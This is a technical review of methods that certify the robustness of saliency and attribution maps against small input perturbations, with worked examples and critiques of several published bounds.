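Suppose σ = 0.2, ρ = 0.03 and p = 0.95, and a pixel in an ImageNet image has a sampled score of 0.90. With 8,192 noisy copies, c is 0.031. Subtracting c from the score leaves 0.869, and Φ⁻¹(0.869) is 1.12. Subtracting 2ρ/σ = 0.3 leaves 0.82, which converts back to a score of 0.794, and subtracting c again leaves 0.763. The pixel provably outranks every pixel with a sampled score of about 0.76 or less.

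| Noisy copies | c | Scores that a pixel at 0.90 provably outranks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.395 | None |
| 8,192 | 0.031 | Up to 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 0 | Up to 0.84 |

Smilkov and colleagues found 50 copies enough for their pictures, but a proof needs far more. With 50, even a pixel with a perfect score of 1 would provably outrank only pixels scoring below about 0.09. Halving the margin c takes four times as many copies. The number of pixels matters much less, since it appears inside the logarithm. With 8,192 copies, the margin would be 0.015 for one score alone and only twice that for all 150,528 at once.

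### From pairs of pixels to top-K overlap

Theorem 2 turns these comparisons into a bound on top-K overlap. Write h̃₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th largest score in the sampled map of the original image. The certified overlap is the largest i, up to K, for which

L̂(h̃₍ᵢ₎(x)) ≥ h̃₍₂ₖ₋ᵢ₎(x),

where the subscript on the right stands for rank 2K − i. With K = 10 and i = 7, for example, the test compares the 7th-highest pixel with the 13th.

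To see why these are the right ranks, suppose that the 7th pixel passes the test against the 13th. Then each of the first seven pixels provably outranks every pixel from the 13th down. If a perturbation left only six of the original ten pixels in the top ten, four pixels from rank 11 or lower would have replaced the others, and at least one of those four would have come from rank 14 or lower. The first seven pixels would still outrank that one, so all seven would be in the top ten, which contradicts the assumption that only six stayed.

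The same argument works for any K and i. If fewer than i pixels stay in the top K, at least K − i + 1 pixels enter from below rank K, and by the pigeonhole principle one of them must come from rank 2K − i + 1 or lower. The first i pixels outrank it, so they must also be in the top K, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than i stayed.

The certificate takes little computation once the scores are available. A program sorts them, starts at i = K and lowers i until the test passes. As i falls, the score on the left of the inequality rises and the one on the right falls, so the test gets easier. Take ten pixels with exact scores of 0.96, 0.90, 0.78, 0.56, 0.42, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, with K = 4 and 2ρ/σ = 0.3. For i = 4, the test compares the fourth score with itself and fails. For i = 3, the shift lowers the third score from 0.78 to 0.68, still above the fifth score of 0.42,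 so at least three of the top four pixels stay.

The theorem is one rank looser than it needs to be. The newcomer in the proof comes from rank 2K − i + 1 or lower, so comparing with rank 2K − i + 1 would be enough. In the example, the fourth score drops to 0.44 after the shift and still exceeds the fifth, so all four pixels stay. As written, the theorem can never certify a full overlap of K out of K. The difference is negligible in the ImageNet experiments, where K is about 30,000.

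The 5 per cent risk of error comes from the random noise in the sampled map of x. If that sample is good, no perturbation within ρ can break the bound, however the attacker finds it. But the theorem compares this sampled map with the *exact* smoothed map of the perturbed image. Anyone who receives the perturbed image will have to sample its map too, and the theorem would need a further margin to cover the error in that second sample.

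### Why ordinary SmoothGrad gets no useful certificate

The proof so far assumes only that the values of h lie between 0 and 1. Gradients can be any size, so Levine and colleagues tried dividing each noisy map by its largest entry before averaging, a method they called Scaled SmoothGrad. The theorems apply to this method but give vacuous bounds.

A few outlier pixels help to explain the failure. Smilkov and colleagues observed that these pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, so a map drawn without capping them may look almost entirely black. Dividing by the largest entry therefore leaves nearly all scores close to zero, with tiny gaps between them. With σ = 0.2, ρ = 0.03 and 8,192 copies, a pixel that scores less than about 0.09 cannot provably outrank even a pixel that scores zero. Quadratic SmoothGrad, which squares the gradients before averaging, shrinks small scores further,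 since a scaled gradient of 0.1 becomes a score of 0.01. The largest certificate Levine and colleagues obtained for it was 0.00023 of K, or about 7 pixels out of 30,106.

Sparsification removes the problem by discarding the gradients' sizes. In each noisy copy, the fraction τ of pixels with the largest gradients gets a score of 1 and the rest get 0. With τ = 0.1, a pixel that is in the top tenth in 90 per cent of the copies has an average score of 0.9. Consistently important pixels score close to 1 and consistently unimportant ones close to 0, so the gaps between scores can be wide enough that the shift and the sampling error together don't close them.

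The sparsified map also measures something slightly different from the ordinary one, namely how reliably a pixel's gradient is near the top. A very large gradient in some noisy copies does not make up for a small one in the others. Suppose that one pixel has a gradient of 1 in every copy, just enough to reach the top tenth each time, while another has a gradient of 10 in 40 per cent of the copies and 0 in the rest. SmoothGrad ranks the second pixel higher, scoring them 1 and 4, but Sparsified SmoothGrad ranks the first higher, scoring them 1 and 0.4. In work published six years later, Anani and colleagues also set the top-scoring share of pixels to 1 and the rest to 0 before smoothing.

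The choice of τ affects the certificate. If the same tenth of the pixels ranked highest in every noisy copy, those pixels would all score 1 and the rest would score 0. For K = 0.2n, the certified overlap would then be only half of K, even though the copies agree perfectly on the top tenth. The other half of the top K would be pixels tied at zero, and the theorem cannot guarantee any order among them.

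### The relaxed version and the median-rank theorem

Sparsified scores jump between 0 and 1, so they have no useful gradient, and a gradient-based attack would fail even if damaging perturbations existed. To test the idea fairly, Levine and colleagues built Relaxed Sparsified SmoothGrad, which has a second parameter, γ, smaller than τ. Pixels in the top fraction γ get a score of 1, those outside the top fraction τ get 0, and those in between get their gradient divided by the gradient at the γ cut-off. A small change to the input now usually changes some of the scores slightly, which gives an attacker a gradient to follow.

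With γ = 0.01, the certificates were very similar to those of the fully sparsified version, though slightly worse. With γ = 0, which means dividing by the largest gradient, they were vacuous again. Capping the top 1 per cent of pixels is therefore enough to make the certificate non-vacuous, which suggests that the outliers were the main problem. Smilkov and colleagues had recommended the same cap, at the 99th percentile, purely to make the pictures easier to see.

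Theorem 3 gives a guarantee for a single pixel that depends only on its median rank. If the pixel's median rank over the noisy copies is τn or better, then under any perturbation within ρ its rank in the smoothed map is at worst

τn / L̂(½).

The pixel is in the top fraction τ in at least half of the noisy copies, so its score is at least ½. In every copy, exactly τn pixels are set to one, so the averaged scores add up to τn. Fewer than τn/L̂(½) pixels can therefore score above L̂(½), and the pixel provably outranks every pixel outside that group.

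With unlimited copies and ρ much smaller than σ, L̂(½) is close to ½. If τ = K/(2n), a pixel whose median rank is in the top K/2 is then certain to stay in the top K. The guarantee is weaker at realistic settings. For σ = 0.2, ρ = 0.03 and 8,192 copies, L̂(½) is about 0.32, so a pixel whose median rank is in the top 10 per cent is certain to stay in the top 31 per cent. With 50 copies, L̂(½) is negative and the theorem gives no guarantee.

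Levine and colleagues prove a more general form of the theorem for any scoring rule that depends only on a pixel's rank and never gives a lower-ranked pixel a higher score. Among such rules, the all-or-nothing one gives the tightest bound of this kind.

### Experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The ImageNet experiment measured certificates and involved no attack. Levine and colleagues computed the certified overlap for a standard pre-trained ResNet-50 on 64 images from the ImageNet validation set, with K = 0.2n and ρ = 0.03, and reported the 60th percentile. Sparsified SmoothGrad obtained non-trivial certificates, while the scaled and quadratic versions obtained almost none. The sample is small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 60th percentile runs from the 48th to the 72nd percentile of the sample. Still, the experiment shows that the method works on full-size images and a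 large network, which many other kinds of certificate could not handle at the time.

To measure robustness under attack, they trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and attacked the maps of 144 images. They adapted the top-pixel attack of Ghorbani and colleagues from the ℓ∞ norm to the ℓ2 norm. The attack starts from a random perturbation of the allowed length that keeps the label, then takes 20 gradient steps to lower the total score of the pixels originally in the top K. If a step would change the predicted label, the algorithm halves the step and tries again, so it can get very close to the decision boundary without crossing it. It runs from five random starting points and keeps the best result. K was a quarter of the pixels, so two unrelated maps would overlap by about 25 per cent.

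Levine and colleagues attacked the relaxed version, with γ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1. It was significantly more robust than ordinary SmoothGrad and about as robust as Quadratic SmoothGrad with the same number of noisy copies. Sparsifying gives a much more useful certificate than squaring, but they detected no extra robustness from it against this attack.

A stronger attack may also have been possible. The gradient of a ReLU network is piecewise constant, so an attacker cannot follow the gradient of its saliency map. Levine and colleagues therefore computed the perturbations on a separately trained softplus network, and these may have been less effective when transferred to the target network. For the maps that averaged 8,192 noisy copies, the attack used only 512. As with any attack, the measured overlaps are upper bounds on the worst-case overlap, and they may be loose.

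At the larger perturbation sizes in this experiment, the certificate was far below the measured overlap, and Levine and colleagues describe it as apparently loose. This is partly due to the formula. When ρ equals σ, a pixel with an exact score of 0.90 provably outranks only pixels below 0.24. When ρ is twice σ, it provably outranks only pixels below 0.003, so the bound guarantees almost nothing, whatever the network. The bound also assumes the worst perturbation for each top pixel and the best one for each rival, although a real attacker has to choose one perturbation for all of them. Cohen and colleagues show how loose smoothing bounds can be by constructing a classifier whose smoothed label is the same everywhere but whose certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero. It is unclear how much of the gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the bound and how much from the attack, since the true worst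 case could be anywhere between the certificate and the measured overlap.

A later comparison found Sparsified SmoothGrad less robust with fewer noisy copies. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, attacked the plain gradient map of a larger network, VGG-16, and tested Sparsified SmoothGrad and their own method on the resulting perturbations. The top-K overlap of Sparsified SmoothGrad was 57 per cent with 30 copies and 48 per cent with 15, and their own method scored roughly 10 points higher. Ties probably account for some of the drop. With 15 copies a pixel's score can take only 16 values, so many pixels tie, and the original method breaks ties at random.

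### Certifying that the map does not change at all

*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) certifies a stricter property without noise or averaging. Its method finds a radius within which the plain gradient map does not change, so the top-K overlap is complete for every K.

The gradient of a ReLU network stays constant until some unit switches between on (a positive input z) and off (a negative one). Up to that point, z is itself a linear function of the image, so the ℓ2 distance from the image to the point where the unit would switch is |z|/‖∇z‖. The certified radius is the smallest of these distances over all the units in the network:

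r = min |z| / ‖∇z‖₂.

A network can compute max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which has only one ReLU unit. At (1.01, 1.00), the unit's input is 0.01 and the gradient of that input has length 1.41, so the radius is 0.01/1.41 ≈ 0.0071. Theorem 1 gives the same radius for the order of the two features.

In a real network with thousands of units, the nearest point at which one of them switches is usually extremely close to the input. For a four-layer network trained in the ordinary way on MNIST, the median radius over the test images was 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel by one grey level out of 255 moves the image more than six times as far. Lee and colleagues also trained networks to enlarge these regions. The median radius rose to 0.0092 at the same accuracy of 98 per cent, and to 0.0297 at 97 per cent. Even these radii understate how stable the maps are, since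 the certificate ends at the first switch, which may change the gradient very little. Randomised smoothing handles this better because it averages over many pieces.

In the network with the largest regions, some regions contained similar-looking images of different digits, such as a 1 and a 7. Because the network is a single linear function throughout a region, the gradient map for any given class score is identical for both images. The map is perfectly stable between them, but it cannot show what distinguishes them.

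The computation is exact, so there is no sampling error, but it needs the gradient of every unit with respect to every input value. Lee and colleagues obtain these gradients by running one more forward pass than there are input values, all in parallel. This takes 785 passes for MNIST and about 270,000 for 299 by 299 colour photographs from the Caltech-256 dataset. They did not compute certificates for Caltech-256 because that would have required a cluster of graphics processors. Instead, they searched for damaging perturbations and found that their training reduced the median of the largest ℓ1 change in the gradient from 1,118 to 1,047, or about 6 per cent.

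## Later certificates for whole maps and single pixels

The Sparsified SmoothGrad certificate covers ℓ2 perturbations and gives one number per image, the top-K overlap, but does not show which pixels are safe. Researchers have since tried to certify other norms, other measures of similarity and individual pixels, and by 2026 some had moved from images to text and from inputs to the inner parts of a network. Two of the newer bounds, one for ℓ∞ perturbations and one for cosine similarity, have gaps in their proofs that invalidate most of the published guarantees.

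### Rényi divergence and other norms

Liu and colleagues introduced Rényi-Robust-Smooth in 2021, and a journal version followed in 2022. Like Sparsified SmoothGrad, the method ranks the pixels by gradient in many noisy copies of an image. In each copy, the pixel at rank j gets a score vⱼ from a fixed list of scores that fall from the first rank to the last and add up to 1. The final map averages these scores over the copies. A list with equal scores for the top pixels and zero for the rest would reproduce Sparsified SmoothGrad up to scale, but Liu and colleagues used scores that fall gradually.

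Because the scores add up to 1, the map is a probability distribution over pixels. A standard way to compare two distributions m and m̃ is the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(m‖m̃) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σᵢ mᵢ^α / m̃ᵢ^(α−1),

which is zero when they are the same. The key definition is that a map h is (α, ε, L)-Rényi robust if D_α(h(x)‖h(x̃)) ≤ ε for every x̃ within distance L of x. (The published definition has a product sign in place of the sum, but the appendix works with the sum.) Rényi differential privacy sets the same kind of limit on how much the output of a random procedure can reveal about its input.

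For ℓ2 perturbations, the limit comes from the Gaussian noise. If two images are L apart, the distributions of their noisy copies have a divergence of αL²/(2σ²), and no processing of the copies can increase it. One such process is to draw a noisy copy, rank its pixels, and pick one pixel with probability equal to its score. The chance of picking pixel i equals its score in the averaged map, so the two averaged maps also diverge by at most αL²/(2σ²).

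The remaining step is to find the smallest divergence at which the overlap could fall below a chosen share β. Let k₀ be the number of top-K pixels an attacker would have to displace, and let S contain the last k₀ pixels inside the top K and the first k₀ outside it. The cheapest attack makes all the scores in S equal, which takes a divergence of

ε_robust = −ln( 2k₀·m̆ + Σ mᵢ over i outside S ), where m̆ = ( (1/2k₀) Σ mᵢ^(1−α) over i in S )^(1/(1−α)).

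The quantity m̆ is an average that gives extra weight to small scores and approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 1. The overlap then stays at or above β for every perturbation of ℓ2 length up to σ√(2ε_robust/α), where α is chosen to maximise this bound.

For example, suppose four pixels score 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and K is 2. To displace one pixel, an attacker has to equalise the second and third scores, whose geometric mean is 0.245. This gives ε_robust = −ln(0.49 + 0.5) ≈ 0.010 and a certified radius of about 0.14σ. The pairwise test of Levine and colleagues gives a radius of 0.16σ for the same exact scores, so the newer bound is not always tighter for ℓ2 perturbations.

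The method's main attraction was that it covered other norms. Liu and colleagues draw the noise from a family of distributions with density proportional to exp(−|z/s|^b), where b = 1 is the Laplace distribution, b = 2 is the Gaussian, and larger values give a flatter top and thinner tails. They use Laplace noise against ℓ1 perturbations and b = 10 against ℓ∞ perturbations. An ℓ2 certificate also implies an ℓ∞ certificate, but the radius shrinks by a factor of √n, or 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

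In the main experiment, both methods averaged over 50 noisy copies of each VOC2007 photograph. The attack targeted the plain gradient map and could change each colour value by up to 8 levels. Rényi-Robust-Smooth kept roughly 10 per cent more of its top pixels than Sparsified SmoothGrad. The gap was widest with 5 copies, probably because graded scores produce fewer ties. Rényi-Robust-Smooth then kept 51 per cent and Sparsified SmoothGrad 22 per cent. Rényi-Robust-Smooth's top pixels were also more likely to fall inside the labelled object, even compared with a version of Sparsified SmoothGrad that broke ties sensibly.

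The theoretical ℓ∞ bound is less secure. The results for three attack sizes were:

| Largest change to any value | Overlap under attack | Claimed lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.674 | 0.672 |
| 0.03 | 0.656 | 0.508 |
| 0.04 | 0.628 | 0.271 |

The match in the first row is suspiciously close. The attack was designed for a different map, so an attack designed for this one should do more damage, yet the claimed worst case is barely worse than what the existing attack achieved.

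The proof wrongly uses the divergence for a single coordinate as the divergence for the whole image. An ℓ∞ perturbation can change all n coordinates, and with independent noise their divergences add up, so the limit on the total divergence should be about n times as large. Since the divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, restoring the missing factor shrinks the certified size by a factor of about √n, the same loss the method was meant to avoid. The ℓ2 result does not have this problem, because the squared changes to the coordinates add up to the squared length of the perturbation. The measured gain over Sparsified SmoothGrad is also unaffected, because it doesn't depend on the proof.

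### Uniform noise and the angle between two maps

A top-K certificate ignores the sizes of the scores. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, set out to bound the change in the map itself, measured by cosine similarity. They average an attribution g over points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around the image, which gives the smoothed map h(x), and pose the problem

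minimise cos(h(x), h(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

Searching over every δ is intractable, so they look at the two balls instead. The balls around x and x + δ overlap, and the points in the overlap contribute equally to both maps. Only the points that lie in one ball but not the other can make the maps differ. If g never has a length above M, the difference between the maps has a length of at most

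A = M·V_U/V_S,

where V_S is the volume of one ball and V_U is the volume covered by exactly one of the two. This leaves a problem in plane geometry, which is to find how far a vector h(x) can turn when someone adds a vector of length A or less. The published answer, Theorem 1, is that the cosine is at least

T = ‖h(x)‖ / √(‖h(x)‖² + A²).

This is the cosine when the added vector is perpendicular to h(x), but a vector that points slightly backwards turns h(x) further. The true minimum is √(1 − A²/‖h(x)‖²) if A is smaller than ‖h(x)‖. If A is larger, the new map can point in the opposite direction and there is no useful bound.

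The theorem fails for the class score −|x₁| on an input with 784 values, the size of an MNIST image. The gradient is (1, 0, …, 0) where x₁ is negative and (−1, 0, …, 0) where it is positive, so two inputs that differ only in x₁, which is −0.25 in one and 0.25 in the other, have opposite gradients. Smoothing the gradient over a ball of radius 0.5 around each input barely changes it, because in 784 dimensions almost every point of such a ball has nearly the same x₁ as its centre. The cosine between the two smoothed maps is therefore close to −1, but the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.45.

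The correction removes most of the reported guarantees. If a published T is below 0.71, A exceeds ‖h(x)‖ and there is no bound. For perturbations of length 0.5, the reported T ranged from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and from 0.26 to 0.30 on ImageNet. A published T of 0.9 would become 0.87, and 0.8 would become 0.66.

Some of the published numbers are also higher than the printed formula allows. An average of vectors of length M or less cannot be longer than M, so T depends mostly on how much the balls overlap. On MNIST with r = 3.5 and ε = 0.5, the balls share about 5 per cent of their volume, which limits T to 0.46, but the table lists 0.64 for one of the networks.

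Wang and Kong checked the MNIST bound with 200,000 attacked images for each setting and found no violation. This is unsurprising, since an ordinary network is unlikely to behave like the worst possible function. The check also cannot establish a guarantee.

For ImageNet, Wang and Kong report that a cosine of 0.9 at ε = 0.5 requires a smoothing radius of about 75, which they call extremely large. Spread over 150,528 values, however, this is noise with a standard deviation of about 0.19 per value, which is ordinary for SmoothGrad. The radii of 0.5 to 3.5 in their main ImageNet results add noise of at most about 2 grey levels, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even at a radius of 75, the printed formula gives a cosine of no more than 0.53.

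They also attacked the smoothed maps directly on CIFAR-10, with r = 0.5. On a normally trained network, smoothing raised the top-K overlap of Integrated Gradients from 0.47 to 0.53 and that of the plain gradient from 0.34 to 0.39. The results were mixed on networks already trained for robustness, and in one case smoothing lowered the overlap of Integrated Gradients from 0.71 to 0.67.

Wang and Kong write that no earlier work provided valid certificates for attributions using randomised smoothing. They do not cite Levine and colleagues or Liu and colleagues, who had published such certificates five and three years earlier, as ℓ2 bounds on top-K overlap. The earlier and later certificates use different measures, and neither guarantee implies the other. The earlier bounds apply to rank-based scores and do not cover cosine similarity, while Wang and Kong wanted to keep the sizes of ordinary attributions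 such as Integrated Gradients.

The only competing certificate they tested was center smoothing, a general smoothing method for structured outputs. It gave upper limits of 1.2 to 2.0 for one minus the cosine. Maps at right angles have a value of 1, so these limits do not even rule them out.

### Bounding a class activation map layer by layer

Sampling always leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong. CORGI, introduced in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023), avoids this by computing bounds through the network. It applies to class activation mapping (CAM), a simpler relative of Grad-CAM for networks that average each grid from the last convolutional layer and feed the averages to one linear layer. The map is a weighted sum of the grids, using the linear layer's weights for the predicted class, so CAM needs no backward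 pass.

CORGI assumes that an attacker can change every input value by up to δ. An existing tool, CNN-Cert, carries this uncertainty forward one layer at a time and gives a lower and an upper limit for every cell of the last grids. CORGI combines these limits into limits for each cell of the map. Suppose a map cell depends on two grids, one with weight 2 and a value there between 0.9 and 1.1, and the other with weight −1 and a value there between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest possible map value is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, and the highest is 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8.

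If the lowest limit among the original top K cells is at least the highest limit among all the others, no perturbation of size δ can change which cells are in the top K. A binary search finds the largest δ that passes the test. A relaxed version guarantees only that the original top K cells stay in a larger top K₂. It allows K₂ − K of the other cells to have upper limits above the lowest limit among the top K. For one image, Gu and colleagues found that raising K₂ slightly above K increased the certified size considerably, but the gains then levelled off.

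They tested CORGI on a network with four convolutional layers of 8, 8, 16 and 16 filters, trained on 48 by 48 photographs of German traffic signs and about 92 per cent accurate. The maps had 24 by 24 cells, and K was 15. For 100 images from each of two classes, they compared the certified size with the smallest perturbation at which the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues changed the top 15. The median ratio of attack size to certified size was 4.7 for priority-road signs and 5.0 for no-entry signs. The plotted ratios exclude nine images where the gap was very large.

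A factor of five is a fairly small gap for a worst-case certificate, but the certified sizes are tiny. For one no-entry sign, the size was 0.0009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than a quarter of one grey level, so the certificate would cover no other image stored with 256 levels.

The certificate also takes about a minute per image, and Gu and colleagues say that it performs well only on small networks. The limits widen at each layer because the calculation lets every grid reach its worst value independently, although a real perturbation has to produce all those values at once. Smoothing does not depend on the number of layers in this way, which is why the certificates for large ImageNet networks all use it.

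### Certifying each pixel separately

Anani and colleagues (2025) object that a single number per image does not show which parts of the map are robust, and that a few unstable pixels can lower the number. Their certification method labels each pixel as important, unimportant or undecided. It starts with any attribution method and marks the top K per cent of pixels as 1 and the rest as 0. This binary map has the same form as the output of a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, and Fischer, Baader and Vechev had already extended randomised smoothing to such models in 2021.

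The procedure has three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, compute the attribution map for each copy, and mark its top K per cent.
2. For each pixel, count how many copies marked it as 1 and how many as 0.
3. Label the pixel important if the counts show, with high confidence, that the probability of a 1 is above a threshold τ. Label it unimportant if they show the same for a 0. Otherwise leave it undecided.

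The certified radius is the same for every decided pixel:

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

R is the length of the shortest perturbation that could lower a probability from τ to one half, by the worst-case argument for smoothed labels. With the usual settings of σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R = σΦ⁻¹(τ) ≈ 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10.

This argument guarantees that under any perturbation shorter than R, most noisy copies still mark a decided pixel the same way, so an important pixel cannot become an unimportant one. The published theorem, in which the pixel always keeps its label, is slightly stronger than the argument supports. The probability could fall from just above 0.75 to just above 0.5, and the same procedure would then return "undecided" for the perturbed image.

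The method uses the same averaged scores as Sparsified SmoothGrad but compares them with a fixed threshold of one half instead of with each other. The bound therefore has to allow for a shift in only one score instead of two. With exact probabilities, a pixel that scores 0.90 stays above one half up to a radius of 1.28σ, but it provably outranks a pixel at 0.50 only up to 0.64σ. However, the certificate does not guarantee any particular ranking among the important pixels, and the number of important pixels is not fixed and may be zero for an unstable map.

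#### Twelve attribution methods on ImageNet

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Five of the methods pass a signal backwards through the network: the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation (which keeps only positive gradients), Integrated Gradients, input times gradient, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score back through the layers. Five more are CAM and its variants, including Grad-CAM. The last two cover parts of the image: Occlusion slides a patch across it, while RISE applies thousands of random masks and averages them, weighted by the network's output. They did not test LRP and CAM on the transformer because these methods are hard to adapt to it.

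The researchers used 100 validation images that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence, and 100 noisy copies of each image. They computed every attribution both at the input and at the last layer that still has a spatial grid, enlarging the coarse map from that layer to the size of the image. They measured three properties:

- The share of pixels certified as either important or unimportant.
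- Certified localisation. They joined four images of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid and computed the attribution for one of the classes. The score is the share of certified important pixels that fall in the correct quarter, so chance is 25 per cent. Each method had 100 grids.
- Faithfulness. They deleted the certified important pixels, most important first, and recorded how quickly the network's confidence in the original class fell.

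RISE and LRP did best overall. At the input layer of ResNet-18, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels and LRP the second highest, and deleting their top pixels caused the steepest drops in confidence. RISE, LRP and Occlusion all localised almost perfectly when K was 10 per cent. The other backward methods had almost no certified pixels at the input. This fits Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that gradient maps are fragile, and it also means that smoothing cannot help a map whose top pixels change with every draw of noise.

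All the methods certified more pixels at the final layer, where the maps are coarser. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation had the highest certified shares on ResNet-18, yet localised no better than chance. Their maps had become almost constant grid patterns, a practical example of the constant map that is perfectly robust but explains nothing. The researchers trace these patterns to max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small block. In the examples shown from the grid test, every pixel in these maps was certified as unimportant.

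The deletion test did not detect the problem. Removing the pixels these two methods marked lowered the network's confidence sharply, probably because deleting a regular grid of pixels damages any picture. Localisation was therefore the more informative test here, but its score covers only certified pixels. At the input layer, the plain gradient had the best certified localisation at R = 0.10, although it certified only a handful of pixels.

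The share of certified pixels can also mislead when K is small. If a method ranked the pixels at random in each noisy copy and K were 5 per cent, each pixel would have a 95 per cent chance of being marked 0 in any one copy. With enough copies, the procedure would certify the entire map as unimportant. A high certified share is therefore more meaningful when K is larger, or when the share of important pixels is shown separately, as in the paper's charts.

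The appendices extend these comparisons. Raising the noise to reach radii of 0.17 and 0.22 left more pixels undecided on all five networks. Integrated Gradients and input times gradient had almost no pixels certified as important at any of the three radii, whereas the CAM methods still gave clear maps at the final layer. On the transformer, the CAM methods did much worse than on the convolutional networks, but RISE remained robust. On VGG-11, the backward and masking methods localised poorly at the input, possibly because that network has no skip connections to carry the signal back.

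Another appendix varies τ. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.75 improved localisation for nearly all the methods, since only the most consistent pixels passed. At 0.95, no method certified anything, because even if all 100 copies agree, they show with 99.9 per cent confidence only that the true probability is above about 0.93. At τ = 0.75, a pixel needs at least 89 matching copies out of 100, so many pixels with a true probability of about 0.8 stay undecided for lack of samples.

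More noisy copies would help, but RISE, the best method, used 6,000 masks per map, so even 100 copies take about 600,000 passes through the network for one image. Its masks are enlarged from 6 by 6 grids, which makes the maps smooth and coarse before any noise is added. This may explain some of its advantage in robustness, although its good localisation shows that the maps are also informative.

Anani and colleagues also list several certificates that use other measures. Lin and colleagues bound the change in attributions computed by removing features. Dhurandhar and colleagues instead search for the region of inputs over which one explanation keeps a given level of fidelity.

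### Words, neurons and connections

Adding Gaussian noise makes sense for pixels but not for words, so certificates for text usually keep or remove whole features. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* takes this approach for any attribution method, on both vision and language tasks. It certifies "soft stability", which means that adding features to the selected ones rarely changes the prediction. Earlier certificates needed a heavily smoothed classifier and often gave conservative guarantees. Soft stability can be estimated from samples alone, and the paper finds that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 random draws are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. However, sampling can miss a rare combination of features that changes the prediction.

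In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) address the reverse of the usual attack. The attacker changes a few words to change the prediction, and tries to keep the explanation the same so that nobody notices which words are responsible. Wang and Jia aim to guarantee that the altered words are among the highest-scoring ones.

The method is for classifiers that already vote over random subsets of the input. Such a classifier draws many groups of k words from a text of d words, masks the rest, runs a base model on each group, and returns the most common label. Some defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a language model ignore its safety training) use this technique to decide whether a prompt is harmful. The score of word i for the winning label ŷ is

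sᵢ = (1/d) · P(the base model returns ŷ, given that word i is in the group).

The scores add up to the winning label's share of the vote. Changing a word affects only the groups that contain it, so if the overall label changes, every changed vote came from a group with an altered word.

A text of 10 words has 45 possible groups of 2, and each word appears in 9 of them. Suppose 25 groups vote "harmful" and 20 vote "harmless". An attacker replaces one word, and all 9 of its groups now vote "harmless", including 7 that had voted "harmful". This changes the label to "harmless", by 27 votes to 18. The replaced word scores 0.10, the highest possible value, while the other nine words average 0.056. The attacker can't easily lower the replaced word's score, because the votes that raise it also changed the label.

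EnsembleSHAP's scores also take little extra computation, about 0.03 seconds, because it reuses the votes already cast. LIME or SHAP would have to run the whole vote again for each altered version of the text, so 1,000 versions and 1,000 groups would require a million calls to the base model. However, EnsembleSHAP explains the voting classifier and not the base model, so it is useful only where someone has already chosen to deploy the vote.

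*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) certifies parts of a network instead of parts of an input. A circuit is a small set of neurons or connections that accounts for one behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. Researchers usually find a circuit by running a search algorithm on a set of examples, but replacing a few examples with similar ones can produce a very different circuit. The new method deletes each example with probability p, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this many times. It then uses a threshold τ, as the pixel method does, to label each neuron or connection as inside the circuit, outside it or undecided.

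The certificate covers any combination of up to r additions, deletions and replacements of examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all r affected examples, and the search runs on the same data as before. A component's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, and the formula gives the largest r that keeps the share at one half or more. For τ = 0.95, r is 5 when p = 0.9 but 0 when p = 0.5, so a useful guarantee requires each search to run on only a small part of the data. As with pixels, the guarantee covers the majority vote, and repeating the procedure on the edited data could still leave a component near the threshold undecided.

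Anani and colleagues tested the method on two ResNets, a vision transformer and the language model GPT-2 Small. Leaving out the undecided components made the circuits smaller and often more accurate. On images unlike those used in the search, accuracy was up to 56 per cent higher with up to 41 per cent fewer neurons. The GPT-2 circuits needed up to 80 per cent fewer connections to match or exceed the accuracy of the uncertified ones. These figures are maximums, but they show that a component's stability can indicate whether it belongs to the concept. In the crocodile circuit, the method kept neurons that respond to teeth and classed one that responds to birds as undecided. Concurrent work by Hadad and colleagues instead proves that a fixed circuit stays faithful to the full network under small changes to the input.

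## What a certificate does not guarantee

The certificates of Levine and colleagues and of Anani and colleagues are essentially sound as bounds on smoothed maps. Their usefulness to someone reading a saliency map also depends on how small the changes they cover are, which function the map describes, and whether a stable map is accurate.

### How small the certified changes are

An ℓ2 radius limits the total length of a change but not how the change is distributed. For a 224 by 224 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1, the radii convert into brightness levels (out of 255) as follows:

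| ℓ2 length | Spread evenly over all 150,528 values | Concentrated on one value | Number of values that could change by one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (Levine and colleagues, ImageNet) | 0.02 levels | 8 levels | 58 |
| 0.10 (Anani and colleagues, usual setting) | 0.07 levels | 25 levels | 650 |
| 0.22 (Anani and colleagues, heaviest noise) | 0.14 levels | 56 levels | 3,147 |
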